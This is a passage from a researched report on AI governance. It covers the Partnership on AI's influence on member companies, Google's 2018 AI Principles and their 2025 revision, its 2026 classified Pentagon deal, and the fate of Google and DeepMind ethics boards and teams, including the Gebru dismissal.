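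This often happens when groups seek consensus, and it affects members unequally. A company loses little if PAI takes no firm position on a product it doesn't sell, and it benefits from appearing beside the ACLU. A charity that wants a ban gives up its clearest message, and its name may make a milder one more credible. But the charities did get their criticisms into a document that policymakers might trust more because companies had helped produce it. They could also speak for themselves, as EFF did in separate comments and Human Rights Watch (2018) did when it told the council that its first proposed rules contained no meaningful safeguards against abuse of the tools.

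It isn't clear that companies prevented a firmer conclusion. Some researchers sincerely thought that a good tool could improve on judges' decisions. PAI kept the contributors' names private, and Alice Xiang, who worked on the text for PAI, declined to name the organisations involved when VentureBeat asked. Without those names, outsiders can't compare what the companies and the charities wanted.

PAI's findings did not settle the matter in California either. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Opponents included Human Rights Watch and bail companies. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* reported that many progressive groups wanted to end cash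 bail but feared the new system would jail more people. Courts in the state continued to use risk tools. In 2025 the Judicial Council of California described a requirement to validate the tools at least every three years and publish their accuracy by race and gender. This resembles PAI's tenth requirement, though nothing connects the rule to PAI.

PAI was firmer in 2020 about PATTERN, a risk tool that the federal Bureau of Prisons used to help decide whom to release early during the COVID-19 pandemic. The title of its paper said that PATTERN "should not be used". PAI could evidently reach a definite conclusion about a particular product, but this one belonged to the government. Face recognition was a harder test because several of PAI's members sold it.

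### Why Access Now and Baidu left

Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, it said it had joined hoping to affect how companies behave and had found an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". It did not find that PAI had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult charities systematically.

In its letter, Access Now also described a disagreement that better consultation would not have resolved. It wanted governments to ban face recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It favoured fixed limits and human rights assessments over an approach based on ethics or on managing risk. It said members' views differed so widely that PAI's publications were of little use to its work, and it accepted that those publications could never match its position.

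PAI had published an educational guide to face recognition that year without saying whether anyone should use the technology. VentureBeat reported that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers, while the ACLU, EFF and Amnesty International, all PAI members at the time, had led or supported bans. Amazon and Microsoft had paused sales to police that June, during the largest protests in American history. The companies changed their conduct, but the protests are a more likely cause than PAI, which had not recommended a pause.

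Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be the right body to take a position. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. She also said PAI's work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled the issue internally, but declined to name them. Her reply did little to answer the complaint, because the contest suited the companies anyway and the unnamed cases are impossible to check.

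The search company Baidu, PAI's only Chinese member, left the same year for different reasons. It had joined in 2018. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) quoted Lyons as saying that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Wired's article of the same title (2020) estimated that each of PAI's 23 for-profit members contributed a low to mid six-figure sum, a small amount for Baidu, whose 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. Wired's headline pointed instead to tension between the United States and China. Neither explanation concerns PAI's effectiveness, but the departure left PAI without a member from China's large AI industry.

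PAI's 2025 partner list does not include Access Now, Baidu, EFF, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch. The last three may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's, but PAI lost four of its best-known human rights and digital-rights organisations within about five years. The ACLU, Upturn and the AI Now Institute stayed.

### Evidence that members changed

To show that PAI changed a company, an independent assessor would need to compare the company's conduct before and after it adopted a recommendation, and ideally also with the conduct of a similar company outside PAI. Most of the evidence comes from PAI or the member company itself, and both have reason to report success.

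The best example of a member changing its practices is DeepMind's adoption of the guidance on data enrichment, which Jindal (2022) documented for PAI in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*. DeepMind already had a review process for projects that used data from people. It added a first stage that separates research participants, such as volunteers in an experiment, from workers who label data, and began to assess projects against written guidelines. According to PAI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, DeepMind also decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers.

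Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* records that some DeepMind researchers worried about the cost and the extra time. DeepMind (2022) said that it tried the new policies on a few projects and then extended them to the whole organisation. This is good evidence of a real change, because the rule on cash payments is specific and excludes some suppliers DeepMind could otherwise use. But PAI and DeepMind designed the policies together and reported the results themselves, so their accounts establish what the rules were but are weaker evidence of whether workers ended up better paid.

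Outsiders could test part of this by counting how many of DeepMind's relevant papers since November 2022 involved ethics oversight of data enrichment work, and comparing the results with other laboratories'. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that such oversight was rare in papers from two leading AI conferences. At one of them, ICLR, only 5% of the relevant papers from 2018 to 2022 involved it. Surveying the workers would be a better test, since a paper can mention a review that changed nothing.

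PAI's evidence about Meta, Facebook's parent company, is weaker. In 2021, PAI published recommendations on how researchers should consider the risks of their work before releasing it. According to PAI's timeline, Meta cited them in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. The citation shows that Meta's staff knew of the recommendations, but Meta may already have planned to do what PAI advised.

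The synthetic media case studies are more detailed. PAI published 16 of them in 2024, from organisations including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The first set dealt with consent, transparency and harmful uses, and the second with ways, such as labels, to tell audiences that AI had made or altered something. Google contributed to a final round in 2025, while IBM and Apple appear in neither year's list. The framework's supporters had to submit a case study, so the number published measures compliance with that rule. The companies chose the examples and described them themselves. A more recent case study, which PAI's *Resource Library* dates to June 2026, describes how IBM's responsible technology team gathers employees' feedback about AI.

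PAI has also begun to assess companies that did not volunteer. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. The providers include Google and IBM but not Apple. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 public documents to see what the providers disclosed about their models' effects after release. They divided the subject into four practices and 19 more detailed processes (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

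| Practice | Progress by leading providers, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and violations of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share users' feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI gives two different ratings for the other providers' progress on usage information, so the table shows both. The public now knows more about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but the frequency of most harms is still unknown. For example, providers report sexual abuse images of children, but not how common other kinds of misuse are.

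One finding was that providers, including Google, had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing, more than three years after DeepMind adopted PAI's guidance on data enrichment. Publishing research on labour risks is different from following a purchasing rule, so DeepMind may well treat its workers better than before, but its example had not led to open reporting across the industry.

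PAI deserves some credit for publishing a finding that reflects badly on its members. Seven of the 13 providers were partners at the end of 2025: Amazon, the Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ratings separate leading providers from the rest but don't group them by PAI membership, so they can't show whether membership made a difference.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), produced by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, allows a rough comparison of PAI partners with other companies. It scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. IBM, a PAI partner, scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while the average was about 41. But the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, were not on PAI's list of partners. The other four partners in the index, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI,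 were in a middle group with Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were outside PAI.

PAI membership therefore does little to predict a company's score, and the company's customers seem to matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand to know how a model was built. PAI's partners generally didn't improve, either. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Amazon's by 2. Some of the decline is probably due to the researchers changing the index's questions and making several harder. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% the year before.

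The index now includes a question about data workers' pay, location and legal protections, which could become a regular check on the issues PAI's guidance covers. It can't directly measure DeepMind's change, because the first edition came out in 2023, after the new policies were in place. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) helps explain why such disclosures are scarce. It found through interviews that developers often treat reporting on data sources and content moderators' labour as a low priority unless it helps to sell a product or a regulation requires it.

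## What did Google promise in its AI Principles, and did the promise last?

In its AI Principles of June 2018, Google promised to refuse some customers, which the Partnership on AI could not make it do. The principles included a list of excluded applications, which Google removed in February 2025 after nearly seven years. In April 2026, it agreed to let the American military use its AI models for classified work.

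### Project Maven

Google's software for Project Maven helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes this analysis as part of how the military chose targets, although the software did not fire weapons itself. The dispute was partly about how far a company is responsible for what a customer does with its software, and it arose again over later contracts.

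*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of employees resigned in May, after the staff letter of April 2018. About a week before Google published its principles, Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, reportedly told staff that it would stop supplying AI to the Pentagon (Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*). Google let its Pentagon contract expire, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the work.

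Google gave up little money at the time. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts the original contract at a few million dollars and Palantir's later stake in Maven at $13 billion. Few people in 2018 could have known how large the market would become, so the decision is better evidence of how much Google feared losing staff than of how much revenue it would give up for a principle.

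### What the 2018 text ruled out

The seven objectives were that Google's AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these aims. Google treated them as factors to weigh and would proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks, so a project could do badly on one objective and still go ahead.

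The four exclusions looked firmer, but each left Google some room.

| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | What the wording left open | Google's position from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Google itself judged whether the benefits outweighed the harm | Google still weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Whether general-purpose software counts when an army uses it to find targets | No exclusion |
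| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Which norms, and who has to accept them | No exclusion |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Technology with a lawful purpose that a customer uses unlawfully | Google says its work will stay consistent with these principles |

Maven's software fell somewhere between a missile guidance system, whose principal purpose is clearly to injure, and an email service that soldiers happen to use. Its immediate purpose was to recognise objects, as a program for sorting photographs does. But Google also excluded technology whose "implementation" would "directly facilitate injury", and a critic could argue that building object recognition into a targeting process does that. Google defined none of these terms, and Kelleher pointed out on the day of publication that it was unclear which weapons the company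 meant.

The surveillance exclusion was vague for a different reason. Governments disagree about how much they may watch their own citizens and those of other countries, and Google did not name a treaty or court whose rules it would follow. Kelleher added that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time. Still, critics could use the wording to object to surveillance that was legal in the customer's country, because Google had chosen a standard outside that country's law.

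Google said it would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help. A later official copy, Google's *AI Principles*, leaves out the paragraph about this work, so someone who read only that copy could easily have thought that Google had withdrawn from military work. The later copy does add a warning that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

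A little-noticed clause in the seventh objective turned out to matter most. In it, Google said it would consider whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". This made it easier to justify selling an army the same product as other customers than building it a custom one. Google also promised only to "work to limit" harmful uses. CNBC noted that Google's earlier guidelines had been more explicit, and Google reportedly explained that it couldn't control every use of its technology. An engineer could at least cite the policy against a plainly lethal product, so The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) was too harsh in dismissing all of it as broad and useless.

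### How Google applied the principles

Six months after Google published the principles, Kent Walker, who ran its legal and policy work, described the review process in a public update. A "responsible innovation" team first assessed each product or deal, with help from specialists in ethics, human rights, privacy and law. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Reviewers could approve a project, ask for changes, or recommend that Google hold off. Walker said they had completed more than 100 reviews, and that most of the projects fitted the principles.

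Google's best-known refusal was to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Such a service would have let customers compare a face in one picture with a collection of others, whether to unlock a door or to identify people at a demonstration. This was a real commercial restraint, because Google's rivals were selling the technology, but Google described it as a delay and set no criteria for ending it.

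In October 2018 Google also dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to the principles. Google said it could not be sure the work would comply with them, but also that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. The principles may therefore have stopped a large deal, or they may have given Google a respectable reason to drop a bid it expected to lose.

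DeepMind has its own Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research, projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who also sits on PAI's board. All these reviewers work for the company whose projects they judge, and an outside advisory council that Google announced in 2019 never began work. Google chooses which decisions to report, so outsiders can see a few refusals but can't compare them with the approvals.

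Some approvals became public anyway. In 2021, while the exclusions were in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reports that the companies agreed they could not shut the services down or deny them to particular government entities. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But a company that agrees not to refuse service to any part of a government gives up one of the main ways to "limit" harmful uses. In December 2022, Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

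Staff objected to these deals with less success than in 2018. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts (GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*). That year Google fired dozens of employees who had protested against an Israeli contract. Pichai told staff in a memo that "This is a business" (Nusca, 2025, *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’*).

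### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They called for companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

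These reasons explain why Google might want to work more closely with the armies of democracies. But Hassabis and Manyika named respect for human rights as one of the values democracies should promote, so their reasons don't explain why Google needed to drop the exclusion for surveillance that violates international norms. Their post also didn't mention that Google was removing either exclusion. When a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

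AFP also noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier, and that Trump had quickly cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. Google may have been responding to the new administration, to the growing defence market, or to both.

Hassabis and Manyika kept the 2018 text's test of whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and its distinction between specially built and widely available technology. Both rely on Google's own judgement. They removed the two exclusions that an outsider could most easily have used to accuse Google of breaking its word.

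The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected the next day. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), it called the new language vague and said Google should "honor its previous commitments and prioritize preventing harm over profit". On 19 February Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they noted that current and former employees were worried and that the new text gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked him seven questions, including whether Google was already developing weapons and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Pichai had no legal duty to answer, because changing a voluntary text broke no law.

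### Classified work and new protests in 2026

Google's military business grew quickly after the revision. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot. Hassabis told a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts, according to Claw Times, which cited a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice-president, told the same meeting that the "north star" was whether benefits substantially exceeded risks. In March Google supplied Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for the Pentagon's three million personnel to use on unclassified systems.

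Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. It pulled out on 11 February 2026, after its proposal had succeeded in an early round. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on records, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. A review process could evidently still stop a weapons project a year after Google had deleted the weapons exclusion.

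The larger dispute was over classified networks, where the military plans missions and selects targets. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

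According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that the Pentagon should not use the models for mass surveillance inside the United States, or in autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

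Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Beatrice Nolan that these terms oblige Google to remove a technical safeguard if it blocks something lawful that the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract offered at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it. Legal experts also told her that American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, even when this amounts to mass surveillance. Under the 2018 text, a critic could have said that such work violated international norms even though it was legal, but the 2026 contract makes American law the only binding limit.

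Google can't easily check whether the Pentagon respects even the non-binding limits, because classified networks are cut off from the public internet and the company can't see what users ask or how they act on the answers. Turner argues that this makes Google's remaining test impossible to apply, since nobody can weigh the benefits of a use against its risks without knowing what the use is. Google could reply that it weighed the deal as a whole, but then a single approval covers every future lawful use.

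Google defended the agreement, telling Reuters that access to its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was "proud" to belong to a broad group of companies doing such work. The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

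Refusing would have carried a serious risk for Google. When Anthropic, a rival AI company, would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, tried to find a compromise. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an internal review body that could tell staff when its advice was overruled. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account had not assessed it when Google signed. Turner resigned. He also disputes Hassabis's assurance to employees that nothing about Google's principles had changed, since Hassabis himself had announced the revision that removed the exclusions. Turner was involved in the dispute and has a grievance, but readers can check this point by comparing the old and new principles.

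AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that in May DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions, to try to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using Google's AI. In June a Google director resigned over the contracts (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making power grids more efficient, also resigned. She told Biddle, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), that she could not stay at a company that would help to kill people. She spoke out even though she said her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, and Breese credits her with helping to make Google reverse its policy of gagging former staff. None of these protests had ended the Pentagon deal by early November.

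### Restraint and its price

The case that the principles restrained Google rests on its decisions to hold back general-purpose facial recognition, leave the $10 billion cloud contest and withdraw from the drone swarm project. There is also evidence from a source with no reason to flatter the company. In March 2026 *The New York Times*, in a passage that Turner reproduces, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned a contract in 2018 and might do so again. Their concern eight years later suggests that the promise was not purely for show, although they were remembering the staff revolt and the lost contract, and might have felt the same if Google had never published any principles.

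The opposing case is that Google kept the promise only while doing so cost it little money. Project Maven brought in a few million dollars. By 2026 the Pentagon was requesting $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group, and a company that refused its terms could lose other customers as well. Google removed the weapons exclusion after Maven and before that request, without consulting the people who had relied on it. It had already taken on Project Nimbus and the Pentagon cloud contract while the exclusion was in force.

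Both accounts are largely right, because they concern different products. On the public evidence, Google has avoided building custom weapons since 2018, even after it deleted its written exclusions. It never clearly promised to keep general-purpose technology from armies. If Google had kept the exclusions, it might have defended the classified deal by saying that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. It would have had much more trouble showing that no "implementation" of Gemini directly facilitated injury, since it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model.

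The principles also depended on employees who could pressure Google to follow them, and those employees had lost much of their power by 2026. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that had made it easier to organise. More than 4,000 people had signed the petition against Maven. A week after Google signed the classified deal, about 1,000 had signed the letter against it, and a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the contract.

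## What happened to Google's ethics boards and ethics teams?

Google's principles could restrain the company only if people with some independence could apply them. From 2014 onwards, Google and DeepMind set up several boards and teams that might have done this, but few of them lasted.

### DeepMind's secret board

DeepMind reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in January 2014. Popular Science wrote in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* that it had "no idea" what that meant. Two years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told The Guardian that the company had convened the board. He said the internal board discussed confidential matters and had so far served mostly to educate its own members. The members' names stayed secret, and in 2017 DeepMind still would not say what they discussed or whether they had formally met.

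Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gives the fullest account of the board's powers, drawing on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. It reports that before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever created AGI, the board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over alone. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

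If Hodson's sources are right, Google gave this board more formal power than any of its later ethics bodies. But that power covered only a technology that did not yet exist, and Hodson does not report who would decide when it did. The agreement presumably would not have covered the sale of a less capable system to an army. Because DeepMind's founders had seats on the board, it was also better suited to protecting the company from Google than to stopping DeepMind from harming the public.

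The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the company's silence, telling The Guardian that because the board dealt with long-term questions, doing the work well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a good reason for the board to take its time, but it does little to justify keeping the members secret. Without names, outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind's board included anyone willing to oppose Google or DeepMind. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly known.

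The agreement would matter much more if AGI were near, as Hassabis now believes it is. In August 2026 he told staff that it felt "close at hand" (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). In the same announcement, he stepped down from running DeepMind to become its chair, and Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Neither man mentioned an ethics board. Three DeepMind engineers told Beatrice Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

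DeepMind's review panel for its health projects was far more open. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and they planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual report. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken considered the panel more window-dressing than oversight, and that Mustafa Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, replied that it was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members could speak openly.

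In November 2018, Google decided to absorb DeepMind's health division, a merger that the panel's members could criticise but had no power to stop. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind now said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the merger did not mean Google could use patient data in its other products.

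### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind launched its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, a few months after the British data regulator found that one of its partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patients' records. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight staff and planned to triple that number within a year. Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, ran it with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. They would write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's own work and study AI's effects on society.

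Legassick and Harding began from the premise that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control". They also published principles for the unit's own research, developed with academics, charities and outside fellows. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the year, names five of the fellows: Bostrom, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and the researcher James Manyika. The fellows were to guide the unit's research but had no say over DeepMind's products.

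Manyika later joined Google as a senior executive and helped write the post that introduced the revised AI Principles of 2025. His move shows how easily an outside adviser can become an insider, though it is not evidence that his advice in 2017 was biased.

The Ethics & Society unit planned to publish its first papers in 2018. In its first months it also brought critics into public discussion, for example at a 2017 Wired event where Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and speakers from Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces discussed biased algorithms and limits on autonomous weapons. The unit's later influence is harder to document than its launch. Google's February 2026 description of how it governed AI did not include Ethics & Society. By then, a larger "AI responsibility" team was doing similar work, such as studying how chatbots affect people psychologically.

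### The advisory council of 2019

Google's best-known attempt to get outside advice, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, lasted nine days after it was announced on 26 March 2019. The council was meant to consider the hardest questions that arose under Google's AI Principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) gives facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military work and the ways AI could help authoritarian states among the council's concerns.

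Google planned to hold four council meetings in 2019 and publish a report summarising the discussions. Walker wrote that the members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". He did not mention pay, and he gave them no power to stop or change a project.

Five of the eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studied privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, who worked on language processing; Joanna Bryson, a specialist in AI ethics; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. The other three were William Burns, a former American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

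Gibbens was a provocative choice only a year after the staff protest over Project Maven, because Trumbull developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. James's appointment caused more anger. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) said the Heritage Foundation took a hard line on immigration and argued against protecting LGBTQ rights. James had also tweeted her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

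Acquisti announced on 30 March that he would not serve on the council because he did not think it was "the right forum" for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. By that evening 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed it.

The protesters argued that James's views bore directly on the council's work. Some AI systems misidentify transgender people, and a Google employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails "for exactly the populations" that Heritage's policies aimed to harm. The signatories wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable groups at the centre of its decisions. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt (*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019) that employees had been asking for this and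 Google had done the opposite.

Google did not respond when Kowitt asked for comment, but Walker's call for diverse perspectives could support including a conservative. Conservatives use Google's products, and in 2019 a Republican was president. Advisers who all shared the politics of Google's staff could have told the company little about how other Americans saw its AI, and their advice might have carried less weight with Republican legislators. James had worked in local, state and federal government, and she would have been one of eight members of a body that made no decisions. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google's motive was more tactical, to appease its right-wing critics. Around the same time, Pichai met President Donald Trump, who tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness".

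This is a better argument for appointing a conservative than for appointing James. Walker's announcement mentioned her long experience in public policy but no experience in technology, and the council was supposed to advise on fairness to groups whose legal protection she opposed. The protesters' position also had a problem, because a company that drops any adviser enough employees object to lets its staff choose its critics.

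On 4 April, Google cancelled the council before its first meeting instead of defending or replacing James, saying that "in the current environment" the members could not work as it had wanted. It said it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions", according to Time. The cancellation removed James, as the protesters had wanted, but it also removed the other members and gave the vulnerable groups no seat. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* counts the council among the failures of company ethics boards.

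### The Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team in Google's AI research division that studied the ethics of AI. They were salaried employees who could publish papers and advise colleagues, but Google reviewed their papers before publication. Before Gebru joined in 2018, she and Buolamwini had shown that some face-analysis software performed much worse on Black women than on white men.

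In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. They warned that such models are expensive, use a lot of energy, can reproduce prejudice and can help people spread disinformation. Managers at Google, which was building such models, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all Google employees from it.

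Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper without waiting for the company's internal review. He also said that it ignored too much recent research on reducing the bias and energy use it described. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She offered to take her name off it if Google answered and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would wait a suitable time and then agree on a leaving date with the company.

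Google replied in December 2020 that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that she had only threatened to resign and that Google had fired her. The two sides largely agree about what her email contained, and on that evidence her account seems more accurate. She had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, but Google chose to make her departure immediate.

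Dean's objection that the paper overlooked relevant research is harder to assess. Reviewers often make this complaint, and the usual remedy is to add the missing research. Removing the names of Google's employees would have left the supposed gaps in place and only separated the company from the conclusions. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers poor, but Google's demand fits a concern about its reputation at least as well as a concern about quality.

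Gebru had also emailed a list for women in her division, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". After she left, about 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter condemning the company, and nine members of Congress asked it for an explanation. Pichai ordered an internal investigation. When it ended, Dean announced changes to how Google handled some employees' departures and reviewed papers on "sensitive" subjects, but Google did not rehire Gebru.

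Mitchell publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru, and Google dismissed her too, in February 2021. She had allegedly used automated scripts to search the company's internal servers for evidence that Gebru had been mistreated. If so, Google had an ordinary security reason to dismiss her, whatever its managers thought of her criticism. But those managers were also judging an employee who was looking for evidence against them, and no independent body decided whether the punishment was fair.

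Gebru founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in December 2021 to continue this kind of research outside a large company. In September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize, for challenging concentrated power in AI.

### PAIR and the Responsible Innovation team

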